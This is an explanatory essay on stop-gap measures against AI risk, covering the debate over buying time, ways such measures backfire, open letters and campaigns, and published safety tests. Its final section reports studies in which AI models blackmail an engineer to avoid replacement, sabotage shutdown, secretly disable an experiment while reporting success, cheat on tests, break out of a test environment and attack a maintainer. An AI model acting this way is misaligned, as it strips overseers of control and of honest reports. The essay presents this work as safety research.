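# Stop-gap measures against AI risk: which are already under way, and which could backfire

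## What a stop-gap is, and how one can make things worse

A stop-gap measure against AI risk is a step that may delay the danger or limit the damage while people look for something better. Examples include laws that cap how capable an AI system may be and security checks at companies that make DNA to order. Such measures do not make advanced AI itself safe, and some may backfire, bringing the danger nearer or making it worse than if nobody had acted.

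In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, listed five such measures. The commenter asked whether anyone was already pursuing them, whether people of good but not exceptional talent could help, and whether any of them was counterproductive. Two were technical. Developers could train models to predict human moral judgements and attach these to other AI systems; if that failed, the failure would at least be concrete evidence of how hard the problem is. They could also build systems that stop once a result is good enough, instead of pushing some target as high as it will go. The remaining ideas concerned institutions and people:

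- lobbying governments for legal limits on what AI systems can do;
- helping companies such as Amazon, which rents out computing power, and IDT (Integrated DNA Technologies), which makes DNA to order, to keep a hostile AI from hijacking their resources;
- translating key texts into Mandarin, so that AI researchers in China would know what their colleagues abroad were afraid of.

The commenter expected all of these to have obvious and possibly disastrous flaws, and compared them to sandbags against a rising tide.

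The list is a response to the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system's aims to match those of the people responsible for it, including in situations that never came up in training. To build a modern AI system, developers set up a very large network of numbers, feed it data, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a system can score well for the wrong reasons. For instance, if people reward answers that look right to them, they also reward answers that fool them. The worst fears concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work humans do. With the wrong aims, such a system might seek power and resist correction. Anyone who thinks AGI will probably arrive before a solution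 to alignment has a reason to want more time.

### The argument over buying time

Buying time means postponing dangerous AI capabilities so that researchers can do more safety work first. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued for this in the essay *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They assumed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away and that existing approaches to alignment would probably fail. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to buy time, and recommended 40 to 60%.

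Their main reason was that a researcher who works on alignment for a year adds one person's work, while one who delays AGI by a year gives the whole field another year. That includes the field's few best people, each of whom they thought might be worth 50 to 100 median researchers. They also expected the skills for buying time to be easier to find, since many people could run a good experiment or organise a meeting between companies, while very few could come up with a new approach to alignment. They roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research, though they were already revising that figure when they published.

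Their proposed measures were narrower than those in the LessWrong question. They wanted safety researchers to talk to the staff of leading AI companies, build tests that could reveal a dangerous model before its release, and turn theoretical worries into experiments. Company leaders who believed in the danger and had something definite they could do about it would then train large models more slowly, hold back releases and publish less. As an example of how publishing speeds up progress, they cited a trick for running parts of the network in parallel, which made Google's language model PaLM about 15% faster and which Google would probably not have used if nobody had published it. They hardly discussed laws in the essay, and admitted that they had little experience with governments. A commenter, Mau, told them that they were overlooking the most powerful actor available.

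Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the world would get a lot worse if more people followed this advice. He counted buying time among the best things he could do himself, but the thought of a community of 10,000 people all attempting it frightened him. He argued that a group organised around political aims soon stops thinking clearly, and that newcomers suffer most if they spend their first years persuading others of ideas they have not yet examined. In his view, advocates are constantly tempted to exaggerate or lie, and honest people leave. He also thought that outreach to machine-learning researchers had already done damage, because safety people had bent their arguments to fit the format of machine-learning papers, which gave readers the wrong idea of what makes an AI system safe.

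Another critic, probably the researcher Jan Kulveit, said more bluntly that anyone the essay persuaded to switch was unlikely to be good at the work. He thought the essay reinvented the existing field of AI governance without having looked at it, and that an influx of people who understood neither the technical nor the strategic side could easily do harm.

The follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, agreed with many of Habryka's concerns. It warned that many of the measures carried serious risks and would work only if people carried them out extremely well and watched for signs that they were speeding up AGI. This concession weakens the original argument, which relied on ordinary researchers being able to buy time for exceptional ones, but does not defeat it, because the measures require different skills. Demonstrating a failure in an existing model mostly takes technical skill, and the follow-up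 names such demonstrations among the projects with room for many people. Visiting an AI company to argue about extinction takes judgement that few beginners have. Neither side had measurements. Larsen and colleagues described their graph of talent against impact as a rough approximation, and Habryka described his reply as a quick rant.

### Six ways to backfire

The objections in this debate, together with some older ones, come down to a handful of mechanisms.

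A measure can draw in new entrants, meaning people or governments who start building advanced AI because someone has told them how powerful it will be. For example, a defence minister who hears that AGI could decide wars may fund a national AI programme. Habryka thought that warning people about AGI usually has this effect, because they then want a say in how the technology is used. He thought this reaction misunderstood the danger, since he saw accidents as by far the largest risk, and an accident can happen whatever anyone intends.

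Displacement happens when a restricted activity moves to another actor, country or method, possibly a less careful one. For example, a company barred from training a large model in one country trains it in another. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists this concern among the standard reasons for not trying to slow AI: a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies. Larsen himself considered the loss of the lead to a less careful developer the strongest argument against buying time. He answered that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others probably had more than six months' lead over less careful competitors, and that measures affecting the whole field, such as a general reduction in publishing, do not give anyone the lead. Grace adds that displacement is less automatic than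 people assume. Countries with very different cultures have held back from cloning humans without any explicit agreement, though the technique might have given them an advantage. When a scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, he went to prison.

An overhang is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a restriction and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the restriction ends. Suppose a government bans very large training runs for two years while factories keep producing chips. When the ban ends, a company can start a much larger run than anyone would have tried before, and society has had no experience with the models in between. Grace reports a related argument that fast progress now is safer because it makes later progress smoother. How much of the delay is lost to an overhang depends on how much chips and methods improve during the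 restriction.

False assurance occurs when a weak safeguard leads people to drop or neglect stronger ones. For example, a regulator might accept a simple questionnaire about a model's safety and stop asking for independent tests. Habryka feared a similar effect from legislation. He predicted that a law requiring AI systems to be transparent would contain such poor rules that it made them less transparent. He cited nuclear power, where he thought heavy regulation of reactor design had not made reactors safer, but he gave no data. He saw the same danger in technical work, where some people had concluded that OpenAI's language models were already aligned.

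Safety work can also make AI systems more capable, an effect known as capability spillover. A method for getting a model to follow instructions reduces some kinds of misbehaviour, but it also gives the company a better product and more money for the next model. *Ways to buy time* warns that meetings between safety researchers and AGI developers could produce insights that speed up AGI. Habryka thought this had already happened on a larger scale, with talented people joining AI companies to gain influence over them and mainly speeding up progress towards AGI.

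Political backlash is resistance that makes later and better measures harder to achieve. If a clumsy bill would stop university laboratories from doing harmless research, scientists may oppose the next bill without reading it. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected a campaign for regulation to fail, because voters and businesses like what technology brings them, and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace doubts that researchers and advocates are so opposed. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%, and people who believe that have their own reasons to welcome caution.

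### How much time a delay buys

Displacement is the easiest of these effects to put into numbers. Suppose the leading company would build the first dangerous system in week 0, and its nearest rival is L weeks behind. If the leader waits d weeks and the rival carries on as before, the leader's system arrives in week d and the rival's in week L. The time gained before the first dangerous system arrives is therefore min(d, L), the smaller of the two numbers. A delay of six weeks works out as follows.

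| | Rival 12 weeks behind | Rival 3 weeks behind |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's system arrives | week 6 | week 6 |
| Rival's system arrives | week 12 | week 3 |
| Time gained for the world | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Who is first | the leader | the rival |

Every week the leader waits gains the world a week against the distant rival, but the delay uses up half the leader's lead and leaves only six weeks for later. Against the close rival, half the delay is wasted, and the company that did not wait now decides how to handle the first dangerous system. Any delay longer than the lead, L, gains nothing further. If both companies wait six weeks, the world gains six weeks whatever the gap between them, which is why measures that bind a whole industry are worth more than one company's restraint.

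The rule assumes that both companies' systems become dangerous at the same level of capability, that no third company is closer than the rival, and that the leader does not make up lost ground after its pause. If the leader spends the six weeks improving its methods and so recovers four weeks, the effective delay is two weeks. The rule also assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader. But a rival that copies the leader's published work slows down when there is less to copy, and the world then gains more than L weeks. A rival that sees a chance to win may instead hire more people and reach the dangerous level sooner, so that the pause gains less time than the rule predicts, or even loses time.

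Whether a rival speeds up or joins in depends partly on how dangerous it believes the technology to be. Grace shows this with a simple two-player game. A player who builds AI spends one unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes ten units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also some chance that everything is destroyed, in which case each player loses ten. When that chance is 50%, each player does best by doing what the other does. If the other holds back, building loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing. If the other builds, building loses six on average and holding back loses ten.

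The game changes with the chance of destruction. With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if that chance is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. Between those thresholds, a visible pause by one side can lead the other to pause too, and then the min(d, L) rule is too pessimistic. She stresses that the payoffs are made up, so the thresholds are not estimates for the real world.

A rival reaching AGI first is not always a disaster. In another of her models, one side races and spends nothing on safety, but half of the other side's safety progress carries over to it. If an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the careful side does best to put everything into safety and let the racer win, because a rival's win with half of the safety work is better than its own narrow win with none. This result depends on the racer using the work.

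A delay has no value of its own. If nobody is working on safety, a six-week delay means that the same system arrives six weeks later and people are no better prepared for it. Emrik, a commenter on the essay by Larsen and colleagues, expressed this as a formula. Let n be the time left before AGI, p the number of people doing safety work, and m the delay that one person could cause by working on it full time. An average researcher contributes n units of work by staying in research and m × p units by buying time, so they should switch if m × p is greater than n.

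Commenting on Akash Wasil's posting of the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch suggested figures of perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. Under the formula, with 300 researchers and five years to go, a person should switch if he or she could delay AGI by more than about six days. Linch concluded that, because so many people are pushing the other way, buying time looks a hundred times less efficient than research, even though a six-day delay sounds easy.

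The two sums are compatible if progress is proportional to the number of people working on it. Someone who cancels out the work of one developer in 30,000 for five years delays AGI by about an hour and a half. This gives the 300 researchers a combined 18 or so extra days of work, but the person has given up five years. To break even, one person has to cancel out a hundred developers. Talking one engineer into a different job will not achieve that, but a rule that a whole company or country follows might. Habryka's alarm rests on the same arithmetic, because a campaigner who brings AGI one week nearer takes 300 researcher-weeks from the field, or almost six years of work.

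Time late in the process is probably more valuable than time now. Larsen and colleagues expected the field to be larger and better informed by then, and to know which kind of system it had to make safe. Researchers might also have AI assistants that make a year of work worth five to ten of today's. A leader that uses up its lead early therefore loses the weeks that could have been most useful. Larsen and colleagues also concede that each researcher who moves into buying time leaves one fewer to use that time.

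Developers also have to apply what the researchers find. The commenter TW123 objected to picturing alignment researchers as working against a clock, because companies might not adopt their results. TW123 saw getting companies to cooperate and care about safety as a main purpose of the work. Larsen and colleagues also doubted that companies would adopt safety measures. They considered a set of measures that a developer might apply to AGI, and estimated about a 20% chance that OpenAI or DeepMind would use any given one if either company built AGI within the next few years.

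## Open letters and public campaigns for a slowdown

Open letters are not binding, but their organisers hope that officials, company leaders and employees will find it easier to act on their worries when they see how many other people share them. Between 2023 and 2026, four such appeals about advanced AI drew wide attention. The demands went from a short pause to an outright ban, and then to a milder request that AI company staff could sign.

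### Four appeals

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies could not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

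A pause that binds everyone is sensible in principle, because a careful company would not lose its lead, but the signers had no means of bringing one about. Fortune (2023) initially counted more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The total later reached 31,810. No government imposed a moratorium, and the leading developers did not agree to a joint pause. Six months would also have been very little time to develop the rules the signers wanted, which were meant to make advanced systems safe beyond reasonable doubt.

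Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular policy, which helps explain who signed it. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The organisers wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it, and they succeeded. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety that November, but the prime minister had met the same three company heads before the statement appeared, so the summit cannot be credited to the statement alone.

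In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signers called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. They set no end date and wanted the ban to stay until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signers. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also listed five Nobel laureates and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The three company heads who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this one.

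FLI's signature counts for this appeal differ. The statement's own site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of letters showed 134,015 in August. The total may have jumped during an alarming summer, or the two pages may use different counting methods.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A week later, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there are no tools for coordinating a slowdown. The signers therefore asked the US government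 to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The first version had 1,171 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of publication, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

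| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

About 4% of the three workforces had signed. That share is a poor measure of opinion inside the companies, because the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, and staff who did not sign may not have heard of the statement in time. Musk's xAI was notably absent. Anthropic supported the statement as a company, and OpenAI agreed that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment.

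The mild wording hides large disagreements among the signers. Dean Ball of OpenAI has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both can support building the means to slow down. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the authors had understated the danger to get signatures. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, they would close it at once and would not begin a joint statement with how much it could improve people's commutes.

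The signers also accepted that no company can usefully slow down by itself, a premise that needs an argument. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites outside experts who give the usual reason, that less cautious rivals would gain ground. But *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi) quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks the danger is now high enough that if one laboratory stops, others will find it easier to stop too. His view matches the middle range of Grace's two-player game, where each side does best by copying the other. Whether the companies are in that range depends on how dangerous their leaders really believe the technology is.

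In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them that their own scientists had called for a "pause button". He reminded them of their companies' promises to stop if they could not control their models, and demanded that they pause now. This went well beyond what the employees had asked for. Some signers may regret it, but they had given him a quotation about losing control that no outside campaigner could have supplied.

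### The groups that campaign

FLI organised two of the four appeals. Its main achievement is building large, politically diverse coalitions of people who agree on almost nothing else.

ControlAI, a group founded in Britain, lobbies members of parliament. In September 2026 it published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Three days earlier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill for such a ban, using a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The government called the bill the wrong approach, and bills of this kind rarely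 pass without government support.

American campaigners have a similar bill. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced its Senate and House versions in late September 2026, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both were in committee that November. The prohibition went from an open letter to draft laws in two countries within a year. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the letter and the bills, and nobody can say how much the campaigns contributed to the bills.

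PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises street protests. More than 300 people joined its march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026, and hundreds marched again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. They wanted the company heads to publicly support a pause. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered a separate protest in October by activists in several American cities. The crowds are small compared with the mass movements that have changed laws, and so far the protests have mainly produced press coverage.

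MIRI is the oldest of the four groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and for most of its history it did technical research on how to make AI safe. It now argues for an international halt. Its biggest public success is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares.

These groups disagree with much of the safety field about tactics. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe accused safety researchers of privately wanting all progress towards AGI to stop while publicly supporting weaker company policies because those seemed achievable. They called this lying and wrote that it also did practical harm, because people kept telling them that they were a minority and that most of the safety community did not want a halt. One commenter replied that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and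 honestly campaign for $15. That is fair, but the campaigner should still say $20 when a politician asks what wage they want. Another commenter doubted that most staff at safety organisations secretly wanted a halt.

### Did the warnings start the race?

The most serious charge against the campaigners is that warnings about AGI persuaded people to build it. Altman supported this charge in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

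The founding histories largely fit this account. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg approached Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, around the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute organised. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded that it almost certainly could not. If so, he wrote, it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first, and he proposed something like a Manhattan Project for AI. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had been warning publicly about AI since 2014, thought the idea was probably worth a conversation. They announced OpenAI that December. In 2021, staff who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic.

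Musk did something similar in 2023. According to Nevada company records, xAI was registered on 9 March, about two weeks before the pause letter Musk signed was published. He presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. The letter cannot have prompted him to found a company that already existed, but it did not restrain him either. Two of xAI's other co-founders signed the extinction statement.

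Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI advocacy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, accepts that much of it has backfired in this way. He recommends telling people that AI is risky, but no longer telling them that it is important. The 2015 email counts against this advice, because Altman already believed that AI was dangerous and had written so on his blog that February. He decided to build it because he also believed that somebody would do so anyway. Campaigners who want to avoid prompting another OpenAI therefore have to dispute that AGI is inevitable, as well as describe the danger.

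Grace says that people routinely leave valuable technologies alone, sometimes for decades. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. These examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely with AI, because neither technology had hundreds of billions of dollars behind it.

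Some AI race would have started without the warnings. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and Google bought their start-up within months. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in 2013. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. None of these developments depended on the idea that AI could cause human extinction. It is harder to judge whether DeepMind and OpenAI would have arisen without the warnings, because they aimed openly at AGI when most researchers thought the goal embarrassing.

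The rule from the previous section also works in reverse. A company that exists only because of a warning brings the first dangerous system forward by its lead over the next developer, plus however much it speeds up its rivals. If only one such company existed, its lead might be a few months. But DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have some connection to fears about AI, so the lead should be measured against the nearest developer without one, which would probably be further behind. OpenAI certainly sped up its rivals. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google treated the release as an emergency and merged its two main AI laboratories. An acceleration of a year or more is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

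The same warnings also created the field that is trying to make AI safe. Musk's money paid for FLI's first round of research grants in 2015, and the safety teams at the large companies employ many people whom Yudkowsky or his readers persuaded. Jan Leike, who once led such a team at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Without the warnings, AGI might be further off, but very few people would be using the extra time to make it safe. The early warnings probably sped AI up, but they may still have been worth it. The case against a new warning is much weaker, since every government and large investor has already heard that AI is powerful.

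### What the public thinks, and whether protest helps

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 64% of the 2,000 US adults FLI surveyed in 2025 wanted efforts to develop superhuman AI to stop, either until developers could prove it safe or for good. The figure combines two different positions, and FLI sponsored the survey shortly before publishing an appeal for such a halt. The figure also does not measure how much people care, and someone who favours a ban when polled may not think of it when voting.

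The US elections of November 2026 are not much clearer evidence of public support for a slowdown. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters opposed AI data centres in many local ballots. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity bills and noise. A voter who objects only to the noise has no reason to oppose training the same model in another state.

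*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from other problems with AI. The experiments don't establish how long the effect lasts or whether worried people go on to support a particular law.

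No comparable study of AI protests exists, so the evidence comes from protests for other causes. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. To test whether the violent protests of 1968 changed votes, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but is unrelated to their politics. He estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%.

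Dickens reached a similar conclusion from his review of protest research. Peaceful protests raised public support, although many people expect the opposite, and some evidence suggests that violent ones backfire. He infers that tamer kinds of advocacy are also unlikely to backfire, though he admits he has no direct evidence for this. The inference is reasonable for a petition or a letter to an MP. It is weaker for PauseAI's marches, because the civil-rights protests were far larger and much of their effect on the public came from the sight of police attacking peaceful people. A few hundred marchers in London will probably neither win over the public nor drive it away. Violence by even one supporter could turn the public against the groups, so they have a strong reason to keep their protests peaceful.

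### Talk of danger as marketing

Critics often suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay said this suspicion is so common because Altman and Amodei describe enormous risks and then take billions of dollars to build the technology they describe.

The commenter's best example comes from a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then asked about jobs. Altman talked about jobs too. The researcher Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, without mentioning extinction. If he used extinction purely as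 advertising, he would hardly have missed this opportunity. But he does not look candid either, because he was vaguest before the people who could regulate him.

The dates of the warnings count against the simple version of the charge that they are advertising. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview, when DeepMind was an obscure start-up with no product. Altman made his statement about the greatest threat in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, and he began his private email to Musk that year by asking whether AI could be stopped. Private emails are not usually meant as advertising. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio, who leads no AI company, give the same warning.

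A company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the kind of slowdown that suits it. If every developer has to slow down at once, the leaders keep their lead. OpenAI can also afford expensive safety rules more easily than a start-up can. *Pacing the Frontier* is open to the suspicion that it serves its signers' interests, because they asked for tools that would bind everyone and gave up nothing themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have seen this weakness. In a comment beside his signature, he urged the laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

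Actions against a company's own commercial interests would be better evidence of sincerity than any statement. If the companies mean what they say, they should sometimes delay a profitable model when no law requires it, let outsiders inspect their work, and support rules that would hurt them more than their competitors. If the warnings are mainly marketing, they should increase around product launches and fade when a binding bill comes up for a vote. Investigators could learn more from internal documents, which might show whether executives discuss the danger with each other in the same terms as they use in public, as Altman did in 2015, and whether anyone in sales helped write the warnings.

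## Publishing evidence that AI is dangerous

People who distrust an AI company's warnings can still judge an experiment, especially if someone outside the company can repeat it. Safety researchers therefore test whether models will lie, cheat or resist their operators when given the opportunity, and publish the results. They hope that a documented failure will persuade developers and officials who have dismissed arguments that AI is dangerous.

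*Ways to buy time* illustrated the idea in 2022 with an invented company, Magma, that is about to release a model. An outside group tests the model and finds it deceives people in certain situations, so Magma delays the release and works on a fix. In the comments, a researcher at an AI company, probably Rohin Shah of DeepMind, wrote that he had asked at least 19 people to make the case for AI risk, and only two had managed it without clear flaws. He would point out that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, mostly did what its users wanted, and ask why a larger version would not do the same. Many had no good answer, though an example of a larger model blackmailing people would be one.

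### What the tests have found

The best-known demonstration comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic gave the model access to email at a fictional company. The emails showed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose him. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on other companies' models. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that models also lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal company secrets. The 96% rate comes from a scenario that gives the model a strong reason for blackmail, so it does not predict how often an office assistant would do this.

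Palisade Research, a safety organisation, tested whether AI models would let people switch them off. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and that several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The highest rate of sabotage was 97%, under instructions that explicitly forbade interference. Palisade's report was not peer reviewed. A model that sabotages shutdown need not have any wish to survive. It may have learned in training that unfinished tasks score badly, but the operator loses control either way.

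Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not share. Nobody can observe a model's aims directly, so their tests count covert actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives secret rule-breaking and deliberate underperformance as examples of such actions.

In a more recent demonstration, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory, where each had to run an experiment to which it had supposedly objected. Each model went through the scenario 20 times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of the secret cases, it disabled the experiment, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when a colleague asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once,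 and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, but told the team.

These numbers are rough. With 20 runs, 11 cases of secret sabotage are compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74%, and zero cases with a rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produce failures, and adjusted this one mainly against two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that the situation might be a test, and a model may behave differently in such runs than in real use. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against ranking models by these rates. They aimed to turn abstract fears into specific failures that developers can measure and guard against.

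Only a few organisations produce most of this evidence. Besides Apollo, Palisade and the companies, they include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with an author on the sabotage study, and METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from its own tests, company reports and confidential submissions. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating.

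### Whether a demonstration changes a decision

The clearest example is Anthropic's response to its own results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says the failures of the Claude 4 models showed that the company had to improve its safety training. Until then, nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations without tool use, which did not prepare the model to act alone in someone's email account. Anthropic changed the training, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on the blackmail scenario and related tests.

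However, Anthropic found the problem in its own checks, before the public knew about it, and released Claude Opus 4 anyway. The result did change how the company trained later models. In 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, mainly because of its hacking ability. In both cases the company could have made the same decision without publishing anything.

Publishing tests lets other companies use them. In its March 2026 study, OpenAI ran an adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario and some of the Apollo tests on its own experimental models. A company may also learn something by preparing its records to share. Anthropic found a fourth real break-in by its models while preparing transcripts for METR.

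Tying a law to a particular experiment is harder. *Pacing the Frontier*, by employees of the leading companies, followed a real break-in, which is harder to dismiss than a test involving an imaginary engineer. There has also been real coercion. When a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Laboratory tests can reveal such behaviour before anyone gets hurt, but sceptics can always object that the researchers invented the scenario.

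Shah thought demonstrations on a large scale would probably do more harm than good. He expected many of them to show failures unlike the ones he worried about, and the most viral one, rather than the most accurate, to dominate the debate. The blackmail test fits this prediction fairly well. It is easy to retell, but a company can fix blackmail and still have a model that sabotages research, which matters more if AI systems are going to build their successors.

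### Helping rivals, and turning scores into targets

Published results may help competitors. A rival that learns a model can find serious security flaws knows it can be done and may put more money into it. *Ways to buy time* therefore recommended limits on publication and cited what it described as Anthropic's commitment not to publish capabilities beyond the state of the art. One commenter thought such restraint was useless because when one laboratory withholds a model, another soon releases an equally good one.

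The essay and its comments offer arguments about this risk, but no case in which a published danger test sped up a rival. The risk depends on the kind of result. Competitors learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from a report that a model blackmails engineers. They learn much more from a report that a model can do weeks of AI research alone, particularly if nobody outside the company has used the model. Once it is on sale, they can test it themselves.

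A published score can also become a target. If an institute ranks models by how well they carry out AI research without help, it may intend a high score as a warning, but investors may see it as a reason to invest, and other companies may try to beat it. There is little direct evidence that danger tests have this effect, and developers already have many other scores to compete on.

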